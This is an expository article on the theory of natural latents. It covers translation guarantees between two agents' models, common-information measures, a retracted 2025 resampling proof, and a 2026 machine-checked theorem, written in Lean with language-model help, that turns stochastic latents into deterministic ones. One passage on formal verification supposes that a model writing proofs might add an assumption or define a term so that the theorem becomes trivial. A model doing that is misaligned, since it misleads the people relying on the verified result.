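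Alice's own mediation error does not appear in the inequality above. Whether a coin favours heads is a poor mediator, with an error of 2.94 bits out of the 3.88 that the batches share, but its redundancy errors are only 0.04 bits each, so every exact mediator determines whether the coin favours heads to within 0.08 bits. For the first four digits of the bias, the bound rises to about one bit out of four. For the first ten, it is 11.2 bits, which is more than the digits contain and so guarantees nothing. Finding a human concept in a machine's model requires the concept to be redundant and the machine's latents to mediate. Mediation on Alice's side helps with translation in the other direction, because it ensures that she can express any redund of Bob's in her own terms.

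Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to scientific theories. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and one of its concepts is a natural latent over them. Any later theory whose latents explain all the interactions between those parts must contain that concept in some form. A scientist could therefore check whether a concept is likely to survive without knowing the next theory.

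### What Alice has to assume

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. It has error terms for mediation and redundancy but none for disagreement about the observables, and even a small disagreement can disproportionately weaken the guarantee.

Alice and Bob also need to divide the data in the same way. Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times, then flips a second coin, with an unrelated bias, 1,000 times. Alice compares the odd-numbered flips with the even-numbered ones. Each set contains 500 flips of each coin, so the two biases, suitably rounded, are approximately a natural latent. Bob compares the first 1,000 flips with the last 1,000. These two sets are independent, so a constant mediates between them. Even if Alice and Bob agree on every prediction, they can't recover her two biases from his constant. The theorem applies only if Bob's latent mediates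 between the same parts of the data over which Alice's is redundant.

Bob's latent can be the memory he uses to make predictions. His rule for the bag of two coins predicts each flip from all the flips so far. Suppose he reads the flips in order and keeps only a running memory, such as a count of heads. After the first half of the flips, his predictions about the second half depend on the first half only through this memory. The memory therefore mediates between the halves, and the theorem applies to it.

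If each half is a single flip, either flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is, so Bob's memory can leave up to 0.94 bits. This guarantees almost nothing, since there is only one bit to learn about the coin. If each half has ten flips, either half leaves only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty, and Bob's memory can leave at most about 0.005 bits. His rule therefore encodes which coin it is, whatever code it uses. The result is less interesting if he stores every flip, because his memory is then X₁ itself, and it was already clear that you could work out the coin from the data.

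### Information without access

The theorem applies to Bob's latents taken together, so it doesn't guarantee that any single one of them corresponds to Alice's concept. If Bob simulates a gas molecule by molecule, his variables determine its temperature, but he may never have calculated an average energy. Someone who already has the concept of temperature can extract it from the simulation, but that doesn't settle whether Bob has the concept himself.

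The conditions also don't limit how hard the extraction might be. Suppose Bob encrypts the positions of the green lines with a fixed key that gives each arrangement its own code. The conditional entropy is then zero and the translation is perfect, but without the key, Alice might need more computing power than exists to translate the codes. No condition written purely in terms of entropy can rule this out, because replacing a latent's values with codes in this way leaves all the entropies unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell claim translatability only "in principle", and they acknowledge that two agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

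A footnote to *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* says that "determined" means only that the conditional entropy is low, which may not imply that some function gives the right value with high probability. Low conditional entropy does imply this for discrete latents, because if h bits of uncertainty remain on average, the best guess is wrong at most h/2 of the time. In the 1,000-flip example, the bound of 0.058 bits means someone who knows the bias can guess the median with an error rate below 3%. The actual rate is about 1.3%.

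### The weaker guarantee for stochastic latents

The value of a stochastic redund may remain uncertain even to someone who has seen all the observables, so a mediator can't be expected to determine it. In their March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell proved a weaker result, "Mediator Bottlenecks Redund". Whatever the redund reveals about the observables, the mediator reveals too:

I(Λ′; X₁, X₂ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ′; X₁ | X₂)

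The right side again consists of the mediation error and two redundancy errors, now in their stochastic form. But this inequality also assumes that Λ and Λ′ are independent given the observables.

A small example shows what can go wrong without it. Let X₁ and X₂ be two independent flips of a fair coin, and let Λ be a third. Λ mediates perfectly, since X₁ and X₂ are already independent. Let Λ′ record whether Λ and X₁ came up the same. On its own, Λ′ carries no information about X₁ or X₂, so both of its stochastic redundancy errors are zero. But anyone who knows Λ can work out X₁ from Λ′, so the redund provides one bit about the observables that the mediator lacks, even though every term on the right side of the inequality is zero.

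The condition is awkward because Alice's latent and Bob's belong to different models. Each model specifies how its own latent relates to the observables, but neither specifies how the two latents relate to each other. Wentworth and Lorell solved this by having Alice redraw her latent from its distribution given the observables, using fresh randomness. The new latent has the same relation to the observables as the old one, but is connected to Bob's only through them. The deterministic version doesn't need this step, because the observables almost determine Alice's latent and the proof above works however the two latents are related.

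Even with the extra condition, stochastic natural latents are unique only in a limited sense, because they can contain unrelated noise. If Alice and Bob each add their own coin flip to the same latent, their results have the same information about the observables, but neither determines the other. Alice could generate her latent from Bob's only by adding noise.

The September 2025 paper removed both the extra condition and the noise by requiring latents to be deterministic. The risk was that many distributions might have a good stochastic natural latent but no good deterministic one. Wentworth and Lorell's August 2025 proof that this couldn't happen contained an invalid step. Their case for restricting the theory to deterministic latents depended on that proof, though the translation theorem doesn't. That case now depends on the machine-checked proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies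 Deterministic*.

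## When a natural latent exists

Alice can use these guarantees only if her observables have a natural latent, and many distributions have none. For two observables, the exact conditions amount to a single criterion. Redundancy requires two functions such that

f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with certainty,

and mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given this shared value. The converse also holds, because either observable determines the shared value, and independence given that value is mediation. Wentworth and Lorell call the equation a deterministic constraint between the observables.

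### Blocks in a table

In a very simple version of the two drawings, both sheets have the same green line, which is horizontal or vertical with equal chance. Each person then adds a purple line to their own sheet, tossing a coin to choose the top or the bottom. Each sheet can show four pictures, and the table gives the probability of every pair.

| First picture ↓ / second picture → | Horizontal, top | Horizontal, bottom | Vertical, top | Vertical, bottom |
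|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, top | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizontal, bottom | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| Vertical, top | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Vertical, bottom | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The table has two blocks, with zeros everywhere else. You can tell which block you are in from either picture, so the block is a redund. Within a block, the probabilities are those of two independent choices, so the block is also a mediator. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post whose main proof later failed, describes the exact case with the same kind of block diagram. In general, an exact natural latent exists when you can reorder the rows and columns so that the table splits into blocks, each of which is a product distribution.

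You can find the blocks by linking each row to every column where their shared entry is above zero, then grouping everything connected by a chain of links. Since f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must agree at every link, they must be constant along every chain. Any exact redund is therefore a function of the block, which makes the block the largest exact redund. The last step is to check whether each block is a product distribution, meaning that its rows are proportional to one another.

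The second step fails, for example, when the two purple lines match only three times out of four while the green line is horizontal. The entries in the first block become 3/16 and 1/16, so its rows are no longer proportional, and no exact natural latent exists. The green line is still the largest redund, but it leaves 0.09 bits of shared information unexplained. If the purple lines always match when the green line is horizontal, the block splits in two and an exact natural latent exists again, with three values.

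If a table has no zeros, every row is linked to every column and there is only one block. The only exact redund is then a constant, and a constant mediates only if the observables are independent. Allowing stochastic latents does not change this, because exact stochastic redundancy requires P(Λ | x₁) = P(Λ | x₂) at every link, so in a table without zeros Λ carries no information about either observable.

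Most realistic models give every combination of values a nonzero probability. For example, if a coin of unknown bias is flipped in two batches of 1,000, the first batch could be all heads and the second all tails, though this is extremely unlikely. Because no combination is impossible, the batches have no exact natural latent, even though they share 3.88 bits of information.

### Three measures of what two variables share

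Information theorists studied the two halves of this problem in the 1970s. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner defined a measure of common information as the entropy of the largest exact redund, or the entropy of the block. Aaron Wyner introduced a different measure in 1975, as *Information-theoretic approximations of the nonnegative rank* (Braun, Jain and colleagues, 2016) recounts. Wyner's common information is the least information about the observables that an exact mediator can carry, or the minimum of I(Λ; X₁, X₂) over all exact mediators.

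Braun and colleagues study Wyner's measure because it gives a lower bound on the logarithm of a table's *nonnegative rank*. The nonnegative rank is the smallest number of nonnegative product tables that add up to the table. Each value of an exact mediator contributes one such product table, so the nonnegative rank is also the smallest number of values an exact mediator can have.

Mutual information lies between the two measures. *(Stumbling Blocks) On the Road to Understanding Multivariate Information Theory*, part of the documentation for the software package dit, warns that mutual information doesn't correspond to a random variable. Two observables can share 0.9 bits of mutual information even when no 0.9-bit variable is contained in both.

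The chain rule gives an identity that holds for any latent over two observables:

I(Λ; X₁, X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = I(X₁; X₂) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁)

The second term on the left is the mediation error, and the last two terms on the right are the stochastic redundancy errors. If Λ is an exact mediator, the mediation error is zero, so the information Λ carries equals the mutual information plus the two redundancy errors. Wyner's common information is therefore at least the mutual information, and it exceeds the mutual information by the smallest total redundancy error of any exact mediator. If Λ is an exact redund, the redundancy errors are zero, so the information Λ carries equals the mutual information minus the mediation error. Gács and Körner's measure is therefore at most the mutual information, and it falls short of the mutual information by the smallest mediation error of any exact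 redund.

An exact natural latent has neither kind of error, so it carries exactly the mutual information, and all three measures are equal. Conversely, if the largest exact redund carries all the mutual information, it has no mediation error and is a natural latent. In the table above, all three measures are one bit.

### When one copy in a hundred is wrong

If the friend copies the green line wrongly 1% of the time, each entry of 1/8 falls to 0.12375 and each zero rises to 0.00125. The table no longer has zeros, so its two blocks merge into one and Gács and Körner's measure drops from one bit to zero. The mutual information falls only to 1 − h(0.01) = 0.92 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

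Wyner calculated his measure for this kind of table. The best mediator is a hidden "true" green line that each person copies independently, with an error rate a of about 0.5%. The two copies then disagree 1% of the time, because 2a(1 − a) = 0.01. This mediator carries 1 + h(0.01) − 2h(a) = 0.99 bits.

The table below shows the same calculation for other error rates. Its last column gives the redundancy error when the latent is the green line on the first sheet. This latent is always an exact mediator, and its only error is the uncertainty about it that remains after you see the second sheet. All figures are in bits.

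| Copying errors | Gács and Körner | Mutual information | Wyner | Redundancy error of the first sheet's green line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.011 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 | 0.469 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With 1% errors, the green line on the first sheet is still a good natural latent. It explains all 0.92 shared bits and has an error of 0.08. With 10% errors, the same latent is barely better than a constant, but the exact criterion gives the same result in both cases. The criterion is so brittle because the blocks depend only on which entries are zero, and nobody could tell from data whether an entry is zero or one in a trillion. A usable theory therefore has to allow errors. With 50% errors, the two green lines are unrelated, and the three measures agree again because the trivial latent is exact.

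### Searching by entropy

If you allow errors, you have to choose between latents that fail in different ways. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* compares the entropy of the largest exact redund with that of the smallest exact mediator. Starting from a constant, you can add information to a redund until it reaches the first entropy, which reduces the mediation error without adding redundancy error. Starting from a large mediator, you can remove information until it reaches the second. Between the two, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. An exact natural latent exists when the two entropies are equal. With 1% copying errors, the entropies are zero and about one bit, so by this measure they are almost as far apart as they could be, even though a latent with an error of only 0.08 bits exists.

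A companion post, *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, suggests a way to search for approximate latents. For a latent that is a function of the observables, the errors are

mediation error = TC(X) + H(Λ) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Λ)

total deterministic redundancy error = n·H(Λ) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Λ)

Here TC(X), the *total correlation*, is the mediation error of a constant latent. For a fixed latent entropy, both errors fall as the sum of the latent's mutual informations with the observables rises. You can therefore maximise that sum for each value of the entropy and then choose the balance of errors you want. For the green line on the first sheet, the entropy is 1 bit and the sum is 1.919, which gives a mediation error of zero and a redundancy error of 0.081. The method still requires a search over possible latents, and even a modest data set has an enormous number of possible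 functions.

### Resampling the observables

Wentworth and Lorell also have a construction that requires no search. It produces a candidate latent X′ by redrawing each observable from its distribution given all the others:

P(X′ = x′ | X = x) = Πᵢ P(Xᵢ = x′ᵢ | X₋ᵢ = x₋ᵢ)

Suppose three people have copies of the same green line and each adds a purple line at random. To redraw the first picture, you look at the other two, copy the green line they share, and add a new purple line at random. You redraw the second and third pictures the same way, always working from the originals. The three new pictures have the same green line as the originals, but their purple lines are new, so they reveal only the green line about the originals.

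Suppose you have three batches of 500 rolls of a die with unknown bias. To replace one batch, you would compute a posterior over the bias from the other two, sample a value from it, and simulate 500 new rolls with that bias. You would then do the same for each of the other two batches, sampling a new value each time.

An earlier version redrew one observable at a time and repeated this many times. *What is it that makes the concept of “pencil” a good abstraction?* applies it to genomes. A stretch of DNA that all the genomes share survives every round. If 10% of the genomes have a mutation, a redrawn genome has it about 10% of the time, whether or not the original did. The newer construction takes only one round, which makes its errors easier to bound.

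The candidate has two useful properties. First, its redundancy error for any observable is an upper bound on its mediation error between that observable and the rest, so only redundancy needs checking. The bound holds because X′ᵢ has the same joint distribution with the other observables as Xᵢ does, so X′ provides at least as much information about them as Xᵢ alone.

The other property is that X′ can't be much worse than the best latent available. If any latent Λ over three observables has a mediation error of ε₁ and strong stochastic redundancy errors of at most ε₂, then the redundancy errors of X′ are at most 9ε₁ + 7ε₂. The proof starts by showing that each observable nearly accounts for the connection between the other two:

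I(Xⱼ; Xₖ | Xᵢ) ≤ I(Xⱼ; Λ | Xᵢ) + I(Xⱼ; Xₖ | Xᵢ, Λ) ≤ ε₂ + ε₁

For example, once you have seen one of the three pictures, the second tells you almost nothing more about the third. The redrawn third picture depends only on the first two originals, and by this inequality either one would have been nearly enough. So you can leave out any one original and still know almost everything the originals reveal about X′. Since Λ mediates between the originals, it must contain nearly all the information X′ has about them. Since any single original reveals nearly everything about Λ that the three reveal together, the same is true of X′.

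### Does the proof still stand?

Checking is worthwhile because a later theorem about resampling turned out to be false. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed that if you redraw a latent from its distribution given one observable, it remains a redund to within a small error. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* credits Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood with disproving this, and proves a substitute with a different measure of error.

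The construction of X′ redraws the observables and doesn't rely on that theorem. Each step of its proof follows from the chain rule for mutual information, and this derivation gives a slightly better bound of 8ε₁ + 7ε₂. The result therefore still holds for three observables. With more than three, the same steps add more error terms, so it is simplest to group the observables into three chunks first.

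The inequality at the start of the proof can also show that no exact natural latent exists. Suppose two of the three people also share a purple line that the third never sees. Their pictures still have one bit in common after you look at the third person's picture, so the mediation and redundancy errors of any latent over the three pictures must add up to at least one bit. The two people who share the purple line do have an exact natural latent between them, made up of both shared lines, so whether one exists depends on which observables you include.

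In the exact case, passing this test is also sufficient. If each of three observables makes the other two independent, then X₁ depends on X₂ and X₃ only through their block. X₂ and X₃ each determine this block, yet they are independent given X₁, so X₁ must determine it too. The block is therefore an exact natural latent over all three.

Wentworth and Lorell tried the construction on their 24 noisy measurements. X′ had a strong redundancy error of 2.13 bits, almost the same as the measured quantity's, and a mediation error of 0.001 bits. They concluded that no latent for this system could have 9ε₁ + 7ε₂ below 2.13. The inequality gives a stronger bound more directly. Given one measurement, 11 of the others still share 1.21 bits with the remaining 12, so the two kinds of error add up to at least 1.21 bits for any latent.

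The construction has practical limits. It requires sampling from the exact conditional distributions, and X′ is as large as the original data, so someone still has to find the green line in it. X′ also contains fresh noise, so it can be a good stochastic latent but is usually a poor deterministic one.

Wentworth and Lorell originally hoped to prove that X′ is an approximate natural latent whenever one exists, including for two observables and under weak redundancy, as with 1,000 separate die rolls. Their proof requires a third observable and strong redundancy, so the other cases remain conjecture. They also conjectured that the joint distribution of X and X′ has a simple exponential form, like many distributions in physics. The standard theorem that would give this form requires every probability to be above zero, but a nontrivial exact natural latent can exist only if some are zero.

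### Is there always a largest redund?

The block is the largest exact redund of any table, even one with no natural latent. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell asked whether something similar is true when redunds may have errors. *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* offered a reward for proving that any two observables have an approximately deterministic *maximal redund*. This would be a latent Ω that meets three requirements whenever the redunds under consideration have stochastic errors of at most ε:

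- Ω is itself a redund.
- Ω contains nearly all the information that any of those redunds has about the observables.
- The observables together nearly determine Ω.

Each requirement may have its own error, ideally no more than two or three times ε. Such a theorem would have implied that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a good deterministic one does too. Wentworth and Lorell expected it to make natural latents easier to compute.

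The answer is no if the errors must stay within a fixed multiple of ε. A reader proposed a counterexample in which X₁ is a random string of n bits and X₂ is a copy of it, except that with probability ε the whole copy is blank. Each single bit of the string is a redund with an error of ε, so Ω must reveal every bit with very little uncertainty. For a given string, Ω must also depend very little on whether the copy is blank. When ε is small enough, Ω must therefore reveal most of the string even when the copy is blank. In those cases X₁ provides about n bits of information about Ω that X₂ lacks, so the average error is about nε, which exceeds any fixed multiple of ε if the string is long enough.

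This example does not rule out a slightly weaker theorem, because X₂ itself would work as Ω if the theorem allowed an error of h(ε). That error is 8 times ε when ε is 1% and 21 times ε when ε is one in a million.

Another example, which extends the drawings, rules out even this. Suppose the two people exchange n sheets, each with its own green line and a 1% chance of a copying error. The green line on any one of the first person's sheets is a redund with an error of 0.08 bits, however many sheets there are. Ω must therefore nearly determine all n lines, while its total redundancy error stays below some fixed limit. The permitted error per sheet, on average, shrinks towards zero as n grows. But the table for a single sheet has no zeros, so a latent with no redundancy error reveals nothing about that sheet's green line. For large enough n, the two requirements contradict each other at any limit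 below one bit. The same argument works however rare copying errors are, so no limit that shrinks to zero along with ε can hold for all pairs of observables.

A weaker theorem could still hold, with a bound that grows with the size of the observables or that covers only certain kinds of distribution. Where a good deterministic natural latent exists, it is the largest deterministic redund to within a small error, so the translation guarantee doesn't depend on the answer. Lorell's machine-checked theorem, which bounds deterministic errors by a constant multiple of stochastic ones, doesn't need a maximal redund either.

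## From stochastic to deterministic latents

Stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data than deterministic ones. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests looking for three measured variables such that any two are independent given the third. Each variable is then a stochastic natural latent over the other two, and checking this requires computing only three conditional mutual informations. Deterministic natural latents give a better guarantee, because Alice can work out her latent from Bob's without adding any noise. If a good deterministic latent existed whenever a good stochastic one did, researchers could test for the stochastic latent and still rely on the better guarantee.

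If a stochastic natural latent exists with zero error, a deterministic one always exists too. Each value of the stochastic latent can occur in only one block of the probability table, so the latent is the block's label plus some noise, and removing the noise leaves a deterministic natural latent. With small errors, the table may have no blocks, and it is much harder to tell which part of a latent is noise.

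### Rounding a coin's bias

For a coin of unknown bias, rounding the bias can remove most of the noise but adds some mediation error. Over two batches of 1,000 flips, the exact bias has a total stochastic error of 1.0 bits.

If you round to ten binary digits, the three deterministic errors add up to about 11 bits, almost all of it redundancy error. With four digits the total falls to 1.6 bits, about 1.6 times the stochastic total. It then rises to 1.7 bits with three digits and 3.0 with one, where nearly all of it is mediation error.

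To prove a general theorem this way, you would have to show that a good cutoff always exists, but some latents have no minor digits to drop. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability k or 1 − k, each equally likely, and the observables are two flips. The latent is the coin's bias, which has only two possible values, so you can either keep it or replace it with a constant. Keeping it makes the largest of the three errors smaller when k is below about 0.08, and using a constant does so when k is between about 0.08 and one half. One reader who attempted the problem found this switch but could not find a general construction that switches at the right point.

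### The proof of August 2025

In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that the conversion always works. They hoped the deterministic errors would be only two or three times as large as the stochastic ones. On 22 August they closed the bounty with a proof of their own, which gave a factor of 9.

A reader's example is the temperature of a bathroom, which affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Suppose that once you know the temperature, you can't learn anything about the mirror from your skin or about your skin from the mirror. Suppose also that once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. You still don't know it exactly, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one.

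The proof had three steps:

1. Draw a new temperature from the distribution you would assign after seeing only the mirror. Your skin can't add anything about this new temperature, so one redundancy condition holds exactly.
2. Adjust the new latent until you can't reduce any of its errors without increasing another.
3. Merge all the temperatures that imply the same probability of a foggy mirror.

Wentworth and Lorell showed that after the first two steps, the third adds no error. In this example, the third step would probably leave two values, roughly "warm enough for fog" and "not warm enough". The example works only if goose pimples and fog change at about the same temperature. The first step was essential, because when they optimised latents numerically without it, the results often lacked the structure that makes merging possible.

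The first step relied on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which claimed that redrawing a latent multiplies its largest redundancy error by at most 9. The proof began by replacing the latent with a blank most of the time. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so it seemed enough to prove the claim for tiny errors.

For tiny errors, the derivation replaces KL divergence with twice the squared *Hellinger distance*, which is the straight-line distance between two distributions after you take the square root of every probability. Straight-line distances obey the triangle inequality. Three short steps lead from the original distribution to the target distribution, so the total distance is at most three times the length of one step, and squaring this gives the factor of 9.

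### The flaw

The substitution works only if the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1 for each outcome. Adding blanks shrinks both probabilities but leaves their ratio unchanged. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of z and the other gives it z/1000, the true divergence is about three times the approximation, however small z becomes.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake in October 2025, after working for about 20 hours to understand the proof and improve its constant. They first found a distribution whose error ratio was above 10, although the theorem allowed at most 9. One of them spent a full day looking for a bug in his code before doubting the proof. With Lorell's help, they then found cases where the ratio grows without limit.

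Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests but dismissed them as rounding errors. Their published plot suggested that the true factor was about 8, which had seemed to support the proof.

Lorell soon proved a version of the resampling step that measures error by Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL divergence. The proof, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, covers mediation as well as redundancy. It did not restore the original theorem, because nearly all the existing theory uses KL divergence.

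The counterexamples disproved only the resampling step, so a good deterministic latent might still exist in every case, even if resampling could not produce it.

### Two bits that usually agree

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen then searched for counterexamples to the conclusion itself, and reported finding none in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026). Their clearest case is two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that disagree with probability q. The green lines on two sheets of paper, with occasional copying errors, have this form.

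A constant latent then has a total error of 1 − h(q) bits, and a copy of the first bit has a total error of h(q) bits, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. No function of the two bits has a lower total error than the better of these two. When q is 11%, both totals are half a bit.

A stochastic latent can do better. If the bits disagree, it takes 0 or 1 at random. If they agree, it takes their common value about 95% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. Its three errors add up to 0.275 bits, so the best deterministic latent has about 1.82 times the total error. This was the largest ratio Harwood and Gillen could find. They showed that any small change to the stochastic latent makes it worse, but did not rule out a better latent that differs more from it, so they described the result as almost a proof. For observables with three values each, the highest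 reliable ratios in their searches were around 1.79.

They had no comparable argument for larger observables. Harwood had noted in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that any function of the two observables has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂), because the two observables together determine its value. A constant or a copy of one observable can always serve as the latent, so the lowest total error is at most the smallest of I(X₁; X₂), H(X₁ | X₂) and H(X₂ | X₁). Harwood and Gillen hoped to show that the errors of a stochastic latent can't be much smaller than this bound.

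A reader pointed out that they can. One example is a pair of strings of 2k random bits that have the same first half and unrelated second halves. The shared half is an exact natural latent, yet all three quantities are k bits. A general proof would need a way to find the shared half, rather than choose between a constant and a full copy. Harwood and Gillen thought an automated theorem prover might manage it within a year or two.

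### The machine-checked theorem

Lorell announced a proof seven months later, on 11 August 2026. He had spent about a month having language models write it in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The theorem covers any two observables with finitely many values. It states that there is a function Δ = g(X₁, X₂) such that, for every latent Λ over the same observables,

I(X₁; X₂ | Δ) + H(Δ | X₁) + H(Δ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

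with C = 1771. The left side is the total deterministic error of Δ, and the right side is C times the total stochastic error of Λ. The same C works for every distribution, however many values the observables have. If each of the three stochastic errors is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so no deterministic error exceeds 3Cε.

The theorem guarantees that Δ exists but gives no practical way to find it. Lorell would like a constructive proof. He did not write out the existing proof in prose because it was too ugly to read.

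Readers, again with a great deal of help from AI models, quickly reduced C from 1771 to 698, then 517, then 96. A complete rewrite that combines several people's work, also checked in Lean, has since brought C below 7.

There is less room to reduce C further. Lorell had guessed from numerical tests that the smallest possible C was about 1.84, but these tests underestimated the worst case, as numerical searches also did for the resampling step. Readers raised the lower limit to 1.948 and then 1.96, and one has now constructed a distribution on a circle of 30 points that requires C to be above 2. This result relies on a computer calculation with exact fractions and guaranteed error margins, but not on Lean. Another Lean proof shows that a factor of 2 is enough when the variables are binary.

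Another contributor extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. The extension covers strong redundancy, weak redundancy and the versions in between.

### What Lean certifies

Lean can check a proof that no person has read. Its kernel, a small trusted program, checks proofs from untrusted sources (Subramanian, 2026, *Lean*). If the kernel accepts every step, the conclusion follows from the definitions and the axioms, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof and however confused the search for it was. Such a check would have rejected the 2025 proof at the step that replaced KL divergence with Hellinger distance.

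The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a set of lecture notes, calls this the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. A model might add an assumption that makes the task easier, or define "redundancy error" in a way that makes the theorem trivial. Someone still has to read the definitions and the final statement, although these are far shorter than the proof.

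The extension to more observables was meant to bound the errors under strong redundancy, but its author noticed after announcing the result that the proof covered weak redundancy instead. Lean had correctly verified a different theorem from the one intended, and the author later added the strong version.

Lorell's original theorem has been checked more thoroughly than most. Another researcher had already written a formal statement of the same conjecture, independently and without AI. With short additions to translate between the two versions, Lorell's proof also proved that statement. The researcher then checked the proof with Comparator, which is harder to trick than Lean's ordinary checks. The statement could be wrong only if two people had separately made equivalent mistakes. This makes the result much more reliable than the 2025 proof, even though far fewer people understand why it is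 true.

### Why the theorem adds up the errors

One reader used Claude Opus 5 to find a counterexample to a kind of theorem another reader had wanted. Under such a theorem, every stochastic latent would have a deterministic counterpart with no more mediation error, and with redundancy errors at most a fixed multiple of the original's.

Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time, so that they share 0.531 bits. Suppose a stochastic latent reveals X₁ with probability λ, independently of X₁ and X₂, and is otherwise blank. It leaves the shared bits unexplained only when it is blank, so its mediation error is (1 − λ) · 0.531 bits. When it reveals X₁, it adds 0.469 bits to what X₂ already provides, so the redundancy error given X₂ is λ · 0.469 bits. The redundancy error given X₁ is zero.

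With λ at 1%, the stochastic latent has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a redundancy error of 0.0047 bits. A constant has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which exceeds the limit by about 0.005 bits. Every other function of the two flips has a total redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times the stochastic latent's. In general this ratio is 1/λ, so it grows without bound as λ approaches 0.

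The stochastic latent has an advantage here because it can mix two deterministic latents in any proportion, and its errors are the weighted averages of theirs. A deterministic latent has to be either the constant or the copy, so if the limit is just below the constant's error, it must be the copy, with all of the copy's error.

This example stops being a counterexample if we add up the errors, because the stochastic latent has a total error of 0.530 bits and a copy of X₁ has a total of 0.469. Mixing alone can't produce a counterexample to the summed version, because an average of two totals is never lower than both of them. The example would also fail if we allowed the mediation error to rise by a small fixed amount, because the constant would qualify once λ was small enough.

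The theorem doesn't guarantee that the mediation error stays below a strict limit, however small C becomes. The total error might be mostly mediation error even if the original latent had none.

### What the constant is worth

The table gives the theorem's limit on the total deterministic error, in bits, for two stochastic totals.

| Total stochastic error | C = 1771 | C = 96 | C = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
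| 0.001 | 1.77 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 177 | 9.6 | 0.7 |

A constant latent has a total error equal to the information that the observables share, so the theorem adds nothing new if its limit is higher than that. With C = 1771 and a stochastic total of 0.1 bits, the limit is about 177 bits, so the theorem is useful only if the observables share more than that. With C = 7, the limit is 0.7 bits.

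The improvement in C makes the result useful for very small errors. Suppose Alice finds a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits. With C = 7, there is a deterministic latent that any exact mediator of Bob's determines to within 0.007 bits, so someone who knows Bob's latent could guess the deterministic latent's value with an error rate of at most 0.35%. With C = 96, the bound on the error rate rises to about 5%. With C = 1771, the theorem doesn't rule out that the deterministic latent is a constant unless the observables share more than 1.77 bits.

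Even with the best constant, the theorem's limit is loose for the coin. The exact bias has a total stochastic error of 1.0 bits at any reasonable batch size, so with C = 7 the limit is 7 bits. Two batches of 1,000 flips share only 3.88 bits, and each batch would need about 76,000 flips for them to share more than 7. With C = 96, the limit is 96 bits, and each batch would need about 10⁵⁸ flips. Rounding the bias to four digits gives a total error of only 1.6 bits with 1,000 flips. When you know a latent well enough to round it sensibly, you can learn far more by calculating the errors directly than by applying the general theorem.

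## Counterexamples, objections and a rival theory

The translation guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables, but a person and a machine could at best assign similar ones. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth, 2024) shows by example that a small KL divergence between two distributions does not guarantee that their natural latents contain nearly the same information.

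### A million-bit channel

The observables are two strings of a million bits each. X₁ is the input to a communication channel and X₂ is the output. If the channel works, X₁ is random and X₂ is an exact copy of it. If the channel is broken, X₂ is a random string independent of X₁. W and B denote the distributions for the working and broken channels.

Alice is almost certain that the channel works, and gives a probability of δ = 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, to its being broken. Bob is almost certain that it is broken, and gives the same tiny probability to its working:

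P(Alice) = (1 − δ) · W + δ · B

P(Bob) = δ · W + (1 − δ) · B

Alice expects the strings to match. Her probability for any matching pair is about 2⁵⁰ times Bob's, because he expects a match only if the channel works. The logarithm of this ratio is 50, so the KL divergence is about 50 bits. The divergence in the other direction is also about 50 bits.

Alice can use X₁ as her latent. It mediates exactly, and she can read it from X₁ with no error. With probability δ, X₂ contains no information about X₁, leaving a million bits uncertain, so the average redundancy error is about a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant, which has no redundancy error and a mediation error of about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are almost perfectly natural, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

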